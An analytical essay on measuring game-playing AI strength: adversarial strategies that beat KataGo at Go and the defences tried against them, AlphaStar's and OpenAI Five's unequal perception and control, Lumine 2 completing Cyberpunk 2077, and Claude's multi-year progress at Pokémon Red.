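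Pelrine did not discover the weakness himself. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring. A program can therefore play strong opponents for years without anyone finding a weakness that a beginner could understand.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program's average-case strength is its mean chance of beating the opponents it usually meets. Its worst-case strength is its lowest chance of beating any possible opponent. Nobody can calculate that minimum for Go, because there are far too many possible strategies, but the program's win rate against any one opponent puts a ceiling on it. KataGo at 4,096 visits won 2.7% of its games against the adversary, so its worst-case strength at that setting can be no higher than 2.7%.

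A program can win almost all its ordinary games and still lose most games against an opponent who exploits a weakness. Suppose it wins 99.9% of games without a ring and 3% of games with one, and rings appear in one ordinary game in 10,000. Its overall win rate is 99.89%, and an ordinary series of matches would not reveal the problem. An opponent who can produce a ring in every game reduces the win rate to 3%, even though the program has not changed.

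### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, Wu began to repair KataGo by having it play a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each defence. The table gives the results at 65,536 visits, 16 times as much search as in the original 97.3% result.

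| Defence | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

In each round of the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defence, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits the new adversary won only 4%, so the defence had made at least some attacks that took little computing power to train much less effective. The 42% in the table is for the adversary from the last round, which took considerably more computing power to train.

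The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu had proposed that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it to what they estimated was top professional level. The original adversary still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits without any new training, and a retrained one won 78% even with the deeper search. Convolution is therefore not the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against itself rarely explores positions that neither side would normally create. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

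One of their adversaries found a weakness unrelated to rings. It arranges the stones so that KataGo gives away two of its own and then cannot make the recapture it needs, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of games against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023 running at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

Versions of KataGo with these defences lose less often than the 2022 version did, and the program can learn to resist any particular attack with fairly little training. But to a person, the new rings look only slightly different from the old ones, and someone who has learned to deal with one can deal with the others. KataGo did not gain that general understanding from its training, even with many examples. The tests ended with the network of May 2024, so they don't show how often a current version would lose. In Go Magic's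 *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses circular groups as one of the things Go programs still have difficulty with.

### Whether KataGo is superhuman

Most people who call Go programs superhuman have meant that the programs beat the best players in the world at ordinary Go, and nothing that Wang or Tseng and their colleagues found casts doubt on that. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues against the label because strong human players can beat the strongest programs. That is correct if "superhuman" means better than every person, whatever strategy the person chooses.

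The adversary arguably had an unfair advantage in training, because it practised for a very long time against a copy of KataGo that could not change. A human champion who lost a ring of stones would not lose another the same way. This objection is weaker against Pelrine, who won under the normal conditions of a public server. People also use these programs in fixed versions, so an opponent who finds a winning trick can repeat it until somebody trains a new version.

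For Go programs, "superhuman" describes very high average strength against opponents who play in the usual way. It does not guarantee sensible play in unusual positions, even ones that a beginner would handle correctly. This weakness barely affects a professional who studies openings with KataGo, because rings of stones almost never appear in openings. But someone who bet on KataGo could lose the bet if its opponent were an amateur who had read the research.

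## StarCraft, Dota and Cyberpunk: whether machine and human played on equal terms

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so a program gains almost nothing from perceiving or acting faster. Many video games run continuously, so a player who notices an attack sooner or gives orders faster can win with a worse plan. When a machine wins such a game, the cause may be better strategy or only an advantage in how it sees and controls the game.

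Developers have gradually reduced the uncertainty about whether machine and human play on equal terms. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat professional players at *StarCraft II* while reading the game's data directly. By December 2026 a program called Lumine 2 was playing *Cyberpunk 2077* from the picture on the screen and controlling it with keyboard and mouse commands.

### AlphaStar and the camera

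In *StarCraft II*, two players gather resources, build armies and fight across a large map. The screen shows only part of the map in detail, so a player has to keep moving the camera. A player directing a battle can't watch their own base closely at the same time, and deciding where to look is a large part of the skill.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) introduced the program of that name and called StarCraft a "grand challenge" for AI research. The program first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by playing against other versions of itself. In December 2018 it had won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. An evenly matched player would do that about once in 1,000 attempts. Wünsch's five losses are weaker evidence than Komincz's, because Wünsch played as Protoss, one of the game's three factions, but specialised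 in another. Komincz specialised in Protoss and still lost 5–0, which would happen to an evenly matched player about once in 32 series.

In these games, AlphaStar could see its own units and the opponent's visible units anywhere on the map without moving a camera, as if it had zoomed out, according to Packt's *Google DeepMind's AI AlphaStar beats StarCraft II pros TLO and MaNa*. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, told Reddit users that the team had relaxed the camera restriction mostly for computational reasons. A game without camera moves lasts about 1,000 moves, and each camera shift would have been another move for the program to learn.

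DeepMind also trained a version of AlphaStar that had to choose where to point the camera, and it lost a live game to Komincz in January. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar lost once it no longer had one of its superhuman advantages. Packt drew nearly the opposite lesson from the earlier wins, in which AlphaStar had switched its attention between places about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. Packt took this as proof that AlphaStar had won through better decisions.

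The evidence is too weak to support either conclusion. A program that wins 80% of its games still loses one in five. The camera version was also newly trained, so it may have been weaker for other reasons. Komincz had already played AlphaStar five times and could have learned from those games. Packt's figure counts how often AlphaStar changed the place where it was acting, but AlphaStar could still observe the previous place after moving, which a person could not.

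### What an average of actions per minute hides

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), the average number of commands a player gives each minute. AlphaStar averaged around 280 APM, according to DeepMind's figure quoted by Rock Paper Shotgun. DeepMind pointed out that this was significantly lower than the professionals' average but conceded that AlphaStar's actions might be more precise.

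A professional's count includes many repeated clicks for the same command, so it overstates how many useful orders the person gives. An average also doesn't show bursts. A program that averages 280 APM over ten minutes makes 2,800 actions. It could make 400 of them in a single 20-second battle, at 1,200 APM, and the other 2,400 at about 248 APM, and still have the same average as a player who kept to a steady 280.

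DeepMind capped the number of actions AlphaStar could take in a five-second window, but AlphaStar could spread them unevenly within it. Under a cap of 20 actions, for example, a program that uses all 20 in half a second briefly acts at a rate of 2,400 actions per minute.

A few seconds at that speed can decide a game. One Protoss unit, the Stalker, can teleport a short distance. A player who teleports each Stalker out of the fight just before it dies, and then brings it back, keeps more of the army shooting and can beat a force that would normally win. With a large group, this takes many accurate clicks in a very short time. A person has to steer a mouse to a small moving target in a crowd and sometimes misses. AlphaStar sent its orders through a software interface, so each order reached exactly the unit it had selected.

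### The Grandmaster version

DeepMind acted on much of this criticism. Its paper in *Nature*, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describes a later AlphaStar that has to move a camera and reacts with delays caused by computation and the network. It also has an APM limit, and its peak APM is substantially lower than that of human players. This answers the main objection to the January figures, which concerned peak rather than average APM. The paper argues that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind, so "removing those constraints changes the nature of the game".

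The program's inputs still differed from a person's. TechTalks' *DeepMind AlphaStar* (2019) points out that it received raw game data, restricted to what the camera would have shown. It never had to recognise a unit from its appearance or pick one out of a crowded picture.

The limits may have improved AlphaStar's strategy. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Wünsch describes its earlier style as "a little bit degenerate" because it often favoured a single unit and ended the game with one perfectly executed attack. He noticed more varied strategies very soon after DeepMind restricted its APM. Wünsch co-authored the *Nature* paper, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account is plausible. Self-play training reinforces whatever wins, so if flawless control is enough to win, a program can become very strong without learning much else.

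From July 2019 the new version played anonymously on the public European ladder, against people who had agreed that they might meet it. By the end of August it had reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8% of players. According to DeepMind (2019), no AI had previously reached the highest league of such a popular esport while playing the full, unrestricted game. The ranking is a better claim than most earlier ones about game-playing AI, because it specifies a reference population and the ladder supplies the human baseline. But it doesn't show that AlphaStar was better than every player, since on a ladder of 100,000 there would be 200 at or above that level, including the best professionals. David Churchill, a computer scientist who manages a StarCraft tournament, thought that AlphaStar was not yet close to a world champion.

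AlphaStar's opponents often did not realise they were playing a program, so they played normally, which makes its rank a good estimate of its strength against ordinary opponents. For the same reason, few of them could study AlphaStar and repeat whatever worked, as people later did with KataGo. AlphaStar lost one game to an army of only flying units, and an opponent who knew it was a program might have tried the same thing again.

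### OpenAI Five and the restricted game

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's main building, and each player controls one hero with its own powers. OpenAI Five was a team of five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by OpenAI's Dota team, covers this match and OpenAI Arena, an online event in which the public could play against the program.

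The match differed from ordinary professional play in several ways. The effects in the table are inferences, since a two-game match can't separate them.

| Condition | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Both teams chose from 17 heroes, out of more than 100 in the full game | The program had far fewer match-ups to learn, and OG could not use most of the heroes they knew |
| No items that give a player several units to control | The program had less to learn, but also lost a chance to profit from fast, accurate control |
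| The program received numbers describing the visible game, instead of a picture | It had exact positions and health for every visible unit at once, without looking around |
| Rules written by engineers chose which items and abilities to buy | The program did not have to learn some of the long-term planning that people do |
| The program reacted after about a fifth of a second | This removed much of the advantage that a computer would otherwise have in reaction time |

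The hero restriction is easy to underestimate. Two teams of five can form about 4.9 million different match-ups from 17 heroes, but more than four quadrillion from 100, nearly a billion times as many. A program doesn't need to train on every match-up, because much of what it learns about a hero carries over to others, but the match gives no direct evidence of how the program would perform with or against the excluded heroes.

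These conditions alone do not explain OpenAI Five's 2019 win over OG. OpenAI's programs had lost to professionals in 2018 at what Rock Paper Shotgun called a cutback version of the game, so the 2019 program must have had some other advantage, and it had trained for much longer. Still, the 2–0 win is only weak evidence that it was the better team, because an equally strong team would win 2–0 a quarter of the time.

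The public games were a much larger sample. OpenAI Five won nearly all of the several thousand games, but a few teams beat it, some more than once. As with KataGo, a very high win rate did not rule out a reliable way of beating the program. OpenAI Five also did not change during the event, so it could not adapt when a team used the same plan again.

### Lumine 2 and Cyberpunk 2077

*Cyberpunk 2077* is a long role-playing game in which the player drives, fights, follows conversations and works through menus. Weihao Tan, Yingtian Zou and colleagues (2026) report in *Lumine 2* that their program finished the game's main story in 23.7 hours. It also completed *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23 hours. As far as its developers know, Lumine 2 is the first program to complete the whole main story of a modern big-budget game.

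Lumine 2's inputs and controls are much closer to a person's than AlphaStar's or OpenAI Five's were. Faisal's *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (2026) reports that it takes in five screenshots a second and has no access to the game's code, memory or hidden state. Head Topics' Japanese summary, *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, adds that it plans its keyboard and mouse movements in batches of 200 milliseconds, at 30 steps a second. Each batch therefore contains six steps, and Lumine 2 can't respond to a new picture until the next batch. It keeps the last 24 seconds of images and up to 15 records of its earlier thoughts and actions.

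Lumine 2 plays in real time, without the game pausing for it, and runs on the same consumer graphics card as the game. The general-purpose models tested in *AtariBench*, by contrast, had no time limit on each move. Lumine 2 has one disadvantage compared with a person: it receives only images, so it cannot hear a gunshot from behind.

Faisal compares the 23.7 hours with the average player's time of about 27.3 hours on HowLongToBeat, a website whose figures are a doubtful baseline because players report their own times. On those figures, Lumine 2 took 13% less time, a small margin given how much is unknown. Faisal writes that the published material gives no success rates for each game and no counts of retries, and that nobody has independently reproduced the results. The 23.7 hours could therefore come from a reliable program or from the best of many attempts. How to interpret the time also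 depends on the difficulty setting and on whether anyone stepped in when the program got stuck. The team has released the trained model, so other people can run their own trials.

*Cyberpunk 2077* was probably in the training data. Tan and colleagues trained Lumine 2 on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, and they single out the expansion *Phantom Liberty* as absent from that data. Lumine 2 also completed the expansion's main story. It could not simply have memorised the route, so this is better evidence of skill than its faster-than-average time. But an expansion shares its controls, menus and style of combat with the original game. For games that were entirely unseen, Tan and colleagues claim only "hours of meaningful progress", not completion.

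*Lumine* (2025), which describes the team's previous program, reports "expert human-level efficiency" in *Genshin Impact*, another role-playing game. That claim refers to the first act of one storyline, which lasts about an hour. The program did comparably well in the next two acts, which take a person about four hours, but part of its training data included recordings of them. Lumine 2 completed the same storyline from a new account in 14.3 hours. This doesn't show that the newer program is slower, because a new account probably has to do a lot of other work, such as gaining levels, before the later missions open. The newer program's advance is that it can keep going for longer. It finished stories that take a person several evenings, while the 2025 program completed missions of up to a few hours.

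Lumine 2's abilities remain uneven. Head Topics describes tests of close combat, shooting, menus, navigation and driving in games such as *Counter-Strike 2* and *Forza Horizon 5*. The first stage of training on games improved all five abilities, but a further stage lowered the shooting score while improving most of the others. Tan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that basic control of the game is no longer the main obstacle. They trace the recurring failures to problems with memory and with learning from recent events, both of which matter a great deal in a story that lasts 20 hours.

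### What equal controls leave open

A machine given the same picture and controls as a human can no longer win by seeing beyond the camera's view or by sending perfect orders through an interface, but its preparation may still be very different. Lumine 2's 10,000 hours of training play average about 75 hours for each of the 134 games. If *Cyberpunk 2077* received an average share, the program had learned from nearly three times as much play as an average person needs to finish the story, while HowLongToBeat's players were mostly playing it for the first time.

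Yet a person who plays games for two hours a day reaches 10,000 hours in under 14 years, and many adults who finish *Cyberpunk 2077* have played about that much. Agent57 needed about 41 years of continuous play for one Atari game, and OpenAI Five trained on tens of thousands of years of *Dota 2*. The gap in experience between machine and human has therefore narrowed enormously, at least in hours played. Lumine 2 also had other preparation, because its developers started from Qwen3.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already been trained on large amounts of other data. Like a human player, it could presumably read the game's menus before it had played anything.

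Even when machine and human use the same controls, the result also depends on which people the machine is compared with. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) is unusually open about this. Four copies of a Google model finished *Minecraft* in 27 hours and 14 minutes, against a HowLongToBeat median of 45 hours for people. That is about 40% less time than a typical player takes, but more than 230 times as long as the speedrun record, which is under seven minutes. The agents played on the Easy setting, by writing 2,783 programs instead of using a screen and keyboard, and their combined playing time was about 109 hours. The finishing time also doesn't show that they died 605 times, or about once every three minutes.

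### When a machine need not share human limits

A developer can argue that a machine has no hands or eyes and so need not be held to human limits. That argument is sound when the claim concerns results. For example, Lumine 2's developers suggest using it to test games, and a studio that wants to find faults overnight has no reason to slow the program down or withhold useful data from it. Giving it pixels and a keyboard is still useful there, because it can then test games that offer no special interface.

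The reply fails when someone uses the result to claim that the machine out-thought its opponent. AlphaStar's ten wins came from strategy, control and a wider view in unknown proportions, so they don't show that its strategy was better. The reply also fails when the limit is part of the task, as DeepMind came to accept for StarCraft.

It is unreasonable to require identical conditions, since no one can give a program a human childhood or practise for 45,000 years. It is more practical to impose one human limit on the program at a time and measure how much of its advantage remains. Firestone proposes this procedure for comparing people and machines, and it can be applied to games. For AlphaStar, researchers could train two versions for the same length of time, one restricted to a camera view and one not, and have each play many games against the same professionals. If both won about equally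 often, the wider view could not explain the victories.

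## Claude and Pokémon Red: large improvement without completion

Fast control, which complicated the StarCraft results, matters very little in *Pokémon Red* because the game usually waits for the player to press a button. The game is hard because the player must keep track, over many hours, of where they have been and what they still have to do. Between 2024 and 2026, Claude went from failing to leave the first house to finishing the game. It became much better long before it could finish, and the improvement that finally let it finish was not the largest.

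### The game and the set-up

*Pokémon Red* came out in 1996 for the Game Boy, a handheld console with a small, low-resolution screen. The player controls a child, seen from above, who walks through towns, forests and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them in turn-based battles. Some obstacles require a special move, such as Cut for certain trees and Strength for boulders. The player earns a badge by beating each of eight opponents called gym leaders. All eight badges are needed to enter Victory Road, a cave where the player must push boulders onto floor switches to open the way forward. To finish the game, the player must then beat four strong opponents and a rival.

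David Hershey, an Anthropic employee who helps customers build AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), began testing Claude on Pokémon Red as a side project in June 2024. He explains in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. He didn't program a route for Claude to follow because that would have tested only whether it follows instructions, which he already knew it does.

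Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes a harness with a basic memory, the image on the screen, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. With each screenshot, Claude gets some information from the game's memory, such as the character's coordinates, and an overlay marks the squares the character can walk on. At each step, Claude writes a short passage of reasoning and sends an input to the game. Claude receives nothing between screenshots, so it doesn't see its character walk or bump into a tree.

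A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long game produces far more. The harness therefore has Claude summarise its situation from time to time and continue from the summary and its files of notes. Hoel (2025), in *AI plays Pokémon, but so does π*, puts the interval at about ten minutes. Claude loses whatever it has not written down, and it may act on a false note for days.

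### From the first house to the third badge

Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house where the game begins. Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?* reports that in June 2024 Claude kept trying to run from battles that can't be escaped, got stuck in a corner and wrote a letter formally requesting a reset. By October it could beat the rival's first challenge and leave the starting town. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town after 14,000 steps. It had filled 31 files with notes, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, because it recorded what characters said instead of what would help it progress.

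Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, won three badges in about 35,000 steps. Julian Bradshaw, a viewer of Anthropic's public Twitch stream, estimated in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) that this took perhaps 140 hours. He based the estimate on a streamed run that reached about 12,000 steps in 48 hours. He wrote that the average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours.

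The streamed runs were separate from the one that won three badges. In the second, Claude took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels. It won two badges, and the run ended at 35,000 steps because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. The same model won three badges in one run and two in another of about the same length, so a difference of one badge between two models would mean little.

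The third streamed run had a better note-taking system, but Claude still spent about 69 hours around Mt. Moon. It repeatedly let all its Pokémon faint, which returns the player to a healing centre outside the cave. Engadget presented this as one of Claude's more novel solutions. Viewers who had followed its written reasoning explained it as the result of a mistake. Route 4 leads to the next city and has the same name on both sides of the mountain, so Claude had inferred that it could stay on the road and avoid the cave. Whenever it wandered into the cave and began to make progress, it let its Pokémon faint so that it could go back and look for a path that doesn't exist. The viewers' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why Claude did this repeatedly. Claude got out of the loop after a second copy of the model, which the harness used as a critic, identified that it was stuck.

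The next four models to play were Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. They generally reached the difficult places faster than 3.7 Sonnet had, but none got much past them. The two main barriers were the gym of the fourth leader, Erika, and the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze where arrows on the floor slide the player along.

### Eight badges and no ending

Claude Opus 4.5 got past both barriers in late 2025. It recognised doors and important buildings as soon as they appeared, and it could usually follow a route again if it had written it down. But it spent about four days and 8,000 steps walking around the outside of Erika's gym, past a tree it needed to cut down. It gave up and went to the hideout, where it spent 9,000 steps failing to use two arrows immediately to its left. When it came back to the gym, it found the tree almost at once.

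Two later buildings accounted for about 70% of the 230,000 steps that Claude Opus 4.5 had taken by the time viewers found it stuck in Victory Road with all eight badges. In the first, Silph Co., it needed a key card that was lying on the floor, but it had concluded that items on the ground were worthless. It searched for about 50,000 steps, more than it had taken to reach the building, and then picked up the card on a visit that seemed no different from the others. The second was a mansion with switches that open and close barriers. Claude could not work out which switch did what, kept writing false conclusions in its notes, and took 112,000 steps to find the key it needed. A person who had this much trouble would almost certainly have stopped playing.

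Anthropic then released Opus 4.6, and Hershey restarted the game with the new model. Anthropic reports that after 14,000 steps, when 3.5 Sonnet had still been in the second town, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten organised files, including one of lessons from its failures. It reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. The earlier model had needed at least 199,000 of its 230,000 steps to get there, so Opus 4.6 was more than six times as fast. Opus 4.6 then failed at the boulder puzzles for months.

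Opus 4.7 solved the puzzles and finished the game in May 2026. It lost a close final battle against the rival, bought healing items and won on a later attempt.

| Model | Badges | Steps | Finished the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | 0 | Not applicable | No, never left the first house |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 14,000, still in the second town | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 in its best-known run | About 35,000 | No |
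| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | About 230,000, including some in Victory Road | No, stuck in Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | About 30,000 to reach Victory Road | No, stuck there for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 | Not comparable, because a step could contain more button presses | Yes, May 2026 |

Opus 4.6 made by far the largest gain in steps, cutting the number needed to reach Victory Road by at least 85%, but it still did not finish the game. People who had watched both models thought that Opus 4.7 was only modestly better than Opus 4.6, and in some respects no better. But Opus 4.7 was better at seeing the floor switches, which had kept Claude from finishing the game.

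As in the calculation with 20 obstacles in a row, unlimited retries don't help at an obstacle that a player can never pass. Opus 4.6 progressed much faster because it did better at many obstacles where the chance of success had been small but above zero, such as finding the key in the mansion. At the boulder puzzles, its chance seems to have stayed close to zero. Someone who looked only at steps would have expected Opus 4.6 to finish easily, while completion alone would not have distinguished it from the model that couldn't leave the house.

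Each of the last three rows describes a single run, and Opus 4.7 had some luck. Earlier in the game it had thrown away the item that teaches Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. Previous versions of Claude had used Dig when they were stuck, and using it in Victory Road would have reset the puzzles already solved. Still, Opus 4.6 had months to try the same boulder puzzles, so the contrast between the two models is based on more than one attempt each.

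### Whether the obstacle was vision or reasoning

Viewers disagreed about what had stopped Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The simplest explanation is that the models couldn't see the switches. NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* quotes the games researcher Julian Togelius as saying that a language model playing a game must first understand what the pixels mean. Claude had always been poor at this. Landymore's *One of the World’s Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck* reports Hershey's suggestion that Claude might do better in a game with more realistic graphics. Anthropic advertised better vision in Opus 4.7, which could pick out the switches and then solved the puzzles.

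One viewer who had watched Opus 4.6 closely disagreed. The viewer said the model often noticed that one tile looked different and sometimes suggested it might be a switch. But it usually took the tile for an item or floor decoration and went back to pushing the boulder at random. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped it with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. If Opus 4.6 could use the description, it must have been able to see the switches at least sometimes. It lacked the idea of finding the switch before moving the boulder, and a lasting memory of what a switch looks like.

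Claude's trouble with the key card in Silph Co. also counts against vision as the only explanation. The harness put a text label on each item and character on the screen, so Claude did not have to recognise the card from its pixels. Opus 4.5 still ignored it for weeks. Opus 4.7 had a switch recorded in its notes and saved screenshots, yet took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing a boulder to the left.

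Vision and reasoning are hard to separate here. A model that sees a tile only vaguely has less reason to pursue the idea that it is a switch, so better vision could lead to better reasoning without any change in the ability to reason. Opus 4.7 was also quicker than Opus 4.5 to give up on a failing approach, which may have helped as much as its vision. Following Firestone's procedure of removing one constraint at a time, Hershey could give Opus 4.6 the coordinates of every switch as text and let it play Victory Road again. If it then solved the puzzles easily, vision was the main obstacle, but if it still pushed boulders at random, the problem was mostly planning.

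### Why step counts are only partly comparable

Hershey changed the harness between models, which makes the table harder to interpret. *Research Notes*, an anonymous account of running several models on Hershey's basic set-up, warns that results in *Pokémon Red* depend heavily on the software around the model.

For Opus 4.7, Hershey allowed longer sequences of button presses in a single step. If crossing a room took 12 presses, raising the limit from three presses per step to 12 would cut the count from four steps to one, even though the character took the same route. One viewer thought Opus 4.7 had probably needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. But the old limit was partly meant to prevent mistakes, so an earlier model might have made more of them with longer sequences.

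Hershey also gave Opus 4.7 tools for enlarging part of the screen and saving screenshots. The enlarging tool was probably a response to the trouble with the switches, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. A less obvious change, letting the model press the A button several times in one step during menus and conversations, may have helped more. It let the model escape from the many random battles in Victory Road while using less of its limited context.

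Other changes made the game harder for Claude. By the time Opus 4.7 played, Hershey had removed the critic, the hints identifying things on the screen, and much of the general advice. qingze's *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* quotes Anthropic's principle that harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own". Anthropic has since shown its model Fable 5 playing from the screen image alone.

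Even the badges are an imperfect comparison between models. Before Opus 4.5 played, Hershey changed how the harness labelled the arrows in the Team Rocket Hideout and made it wait until the character stopped sliding before taking a screenshot. These changes made the hideout somewhat easier than it had been for the models that got stuck there.

The order in which a model tackles parts of the game also affects its step counts. Opus 4.7 often left a dungeon when it struggled and did something else before returning, which added travel time. It even left a dark tunnel to fetch a move that lights up the screen, which a human player needs, although the harness was already showing Claude where it could walk. A chart of steps to each milestone in a fixed order doesn't show these detours.

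Nobody has run all the models in one harness, because a single game takes too long and costs too much. The comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is the most reliable of the later ones because the gap was so large. The number of steps Opus 4.7 took is weak evidence of whether it was faster than Opus 4.6. Its success could be partly due to the new tools, but it is hard to attribute to the harness alone, because the model could identify the switches without extra help.

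### The six-year-old and the 26 hours

Bradshaw summed up Claude's play in March 2025 as worse than a six-year-old's, though nobody had measured how six-year-olds do. Sam Marks, the first commenter to object, replied that people get stuck on trivial obstacles too. When he was eight or nine, he could not get out of the first room of *Pokémon Red*, just like Claude 3.0 Sonnet. The exit is a rug by the wall, and the player has to stand on it and press down. Marks wrote that the designers made the rug stick out in a later remake because so many children had this trouble. Another player mistook the exit of a forest for a wall. A third lost a battle at Mt. Moon, thought the game was over and deleted their progress. Abram Brown, who wrote about Claude for The Information, got stuck in Mt. Moon when he was eight.

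Other commenters thought the game seems intuitive only to people who know how games work, because designers test their games on human players and change whatever confuses them. An adult who has never played can get stuck in the opening tutorial. One commenter therefore suggested comparing Claude with people picked at random from around the world. Another replied that they should at least have read everything on the internet about the game, as Claude more or less had. The first commenter then asked for people without hands or eyes. They were partly joking, but each proposal uses a different reference population and would give a different result.

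The 26-hour figure came from self-reported times on HowLongToBeat. The commenter Davidmanheim pointed out that the people who report these times finished the game and cared enough to record how long it took. He doubted that even half of all players finish a Pokémon game. If he is right, the typical player does not finish, and an average over those who do makes people look more successful than they are.

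Bradshaw accepted that the website's figure favours keen players, but called it the most objective number he could find. He remembered taking roughly that long as a child. He also argued that Claude should be compared with people who finish, because it knew a great deal about the game and would not stop trying, whereas many people who never finish lose interest. He said people are much better than Claude at getting unstuck, because they try new things and learn from their mistakes. He thought even a six-year-old who kept at it for as long as Claude did would do much better.

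Davidmanheim replied that the average still leaves out people who tried hard and failed, and probably some who were embarrassed by how long they took. This is true, but 3.7 Sonnet was slower than nearly any reasonable estimate for people who keep going. If the first three badges take a person a third of the 26 hours, or about nine hours, Claude's 140 hours was about 16 times as long. Even if the true average for people who persist were five times the website's figure, they would need about 43 hours for three badges.

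The comparison with six-year-olds is much weaker. Many children of that age can barely read the game's text, and some would never leave the first room. A fair test would count how many reach the third badge without help, and nobody has run one. Bradshaw's reply also assumes a six-year-old would persist for 140 hours, and few would. Marks later said he would have had little to complain about if the claim had been "worse than a 9 year old". He still thought Bradshaw should have considered Claude's memory, vision and planning separately. Its visual memory did seem worse than a six-year-old's, but its planning might not be.

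Later models narrowed the gap in speed without closing it. Opus 4.5 took about 49,000 steps in roughly its first 300 hours. At that pace, the 30,000 steps Opus 4.6 needed to reach Victory Road would take about 180 hours, around seven times what HowLongToBeat's players report for the entire game. Opus 4.7 spent nearly as long on a single boulder as those players report for the whole game. After May 2026, Claude had finished the game, but far more slowly than people who finish it. A commenter on *On Getting Unstuck*, a post prompted by the finish, thought Claude was still worse at this kind of problem than most small children, though that claim also rests on impressions.

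### What people concluded in 2025

Anthropic announced in February 2025 that 3.7 Sonnet was "super effective at trying multiple strategies and questioning previous assumptions". That was true compared with the models that had never won a badge, but it is misleading as a description of how well 3.7 Sonnet did these things, because viewers of the stream could watch it repeat the same mistake for three days. Hershey was more careful, telling The Information that 3.5 Sonnet had shown "glimmers of hope", and Engadget that 3.7 Sonnet might still act on a false assumption for hours, where earlier models would have done so more or less forever.

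Later models supported Hershey's optimism about the direction of progress. They took better notes, left loops sooner and eventually finished the game. He also told Engadget in 2025 that a tiny gain in skill might be enough for Claude to beat it. The last step was small, but it took several more models to get there. He wrongly expected the hardest part to be the Safari Zone, which the player must cross in a limited number of moves. Opus 4.5 got through it in about 8,000 steps.

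Anthropic also expected the skills behind Claude's progress to be useful far beyond games. The runs can't confirm this, because every model played the same game, which they knew from their training data. Opus 4.5 circled Erika's gym for four days, but one programmer reported that it could write a thousand lines of good code in a day if he reviewed and corrected its work. Poor play alone was therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's prediction.

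Press verdicts depended on what the model was compared with, sometimes even within a single outlet. An early article in Futurism compared 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor and found that it was "not doing too badly". Landymore, writing for the same outlet, compared it with the "literal children" who have beaten the game for generations and called it completely stuck. Both descriptions were fair. The press was also right to call its play sub-human, if that meant it was slower and less likely to finish than people who complete the game. Landymore also doubted that progress would speed up, which proved right for the next four models but wrong for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

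Hoel thought that the stream was better evidence of how close AI was to general intelligence than academic tests were. Claude had one of the highest scores on a very difficult set of exam questions, yet it had spent hours in a forest walking between tree stumps it mistook for exits. He compared the game to bowling with bumpers because it is so forgiving. He also mentioned a project that played the game by turning the digits of π into button presses and had left the starting town a few times.

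Hoel had a point, since Opus 4.5 got through Silph Co. largely because nothing stopped it from wandering the building for weeks. But a player can't get very far just because the game is forgiving. Bradshaw first repeated a friend's claim that random button presses had beaten the game. He corrected it after commenters pointed out that the supposed examples had involved human help, and that truly random play would take an absurdly long time. On a scale like the Atari one, where random play scores zero, three badges would be well above zero.

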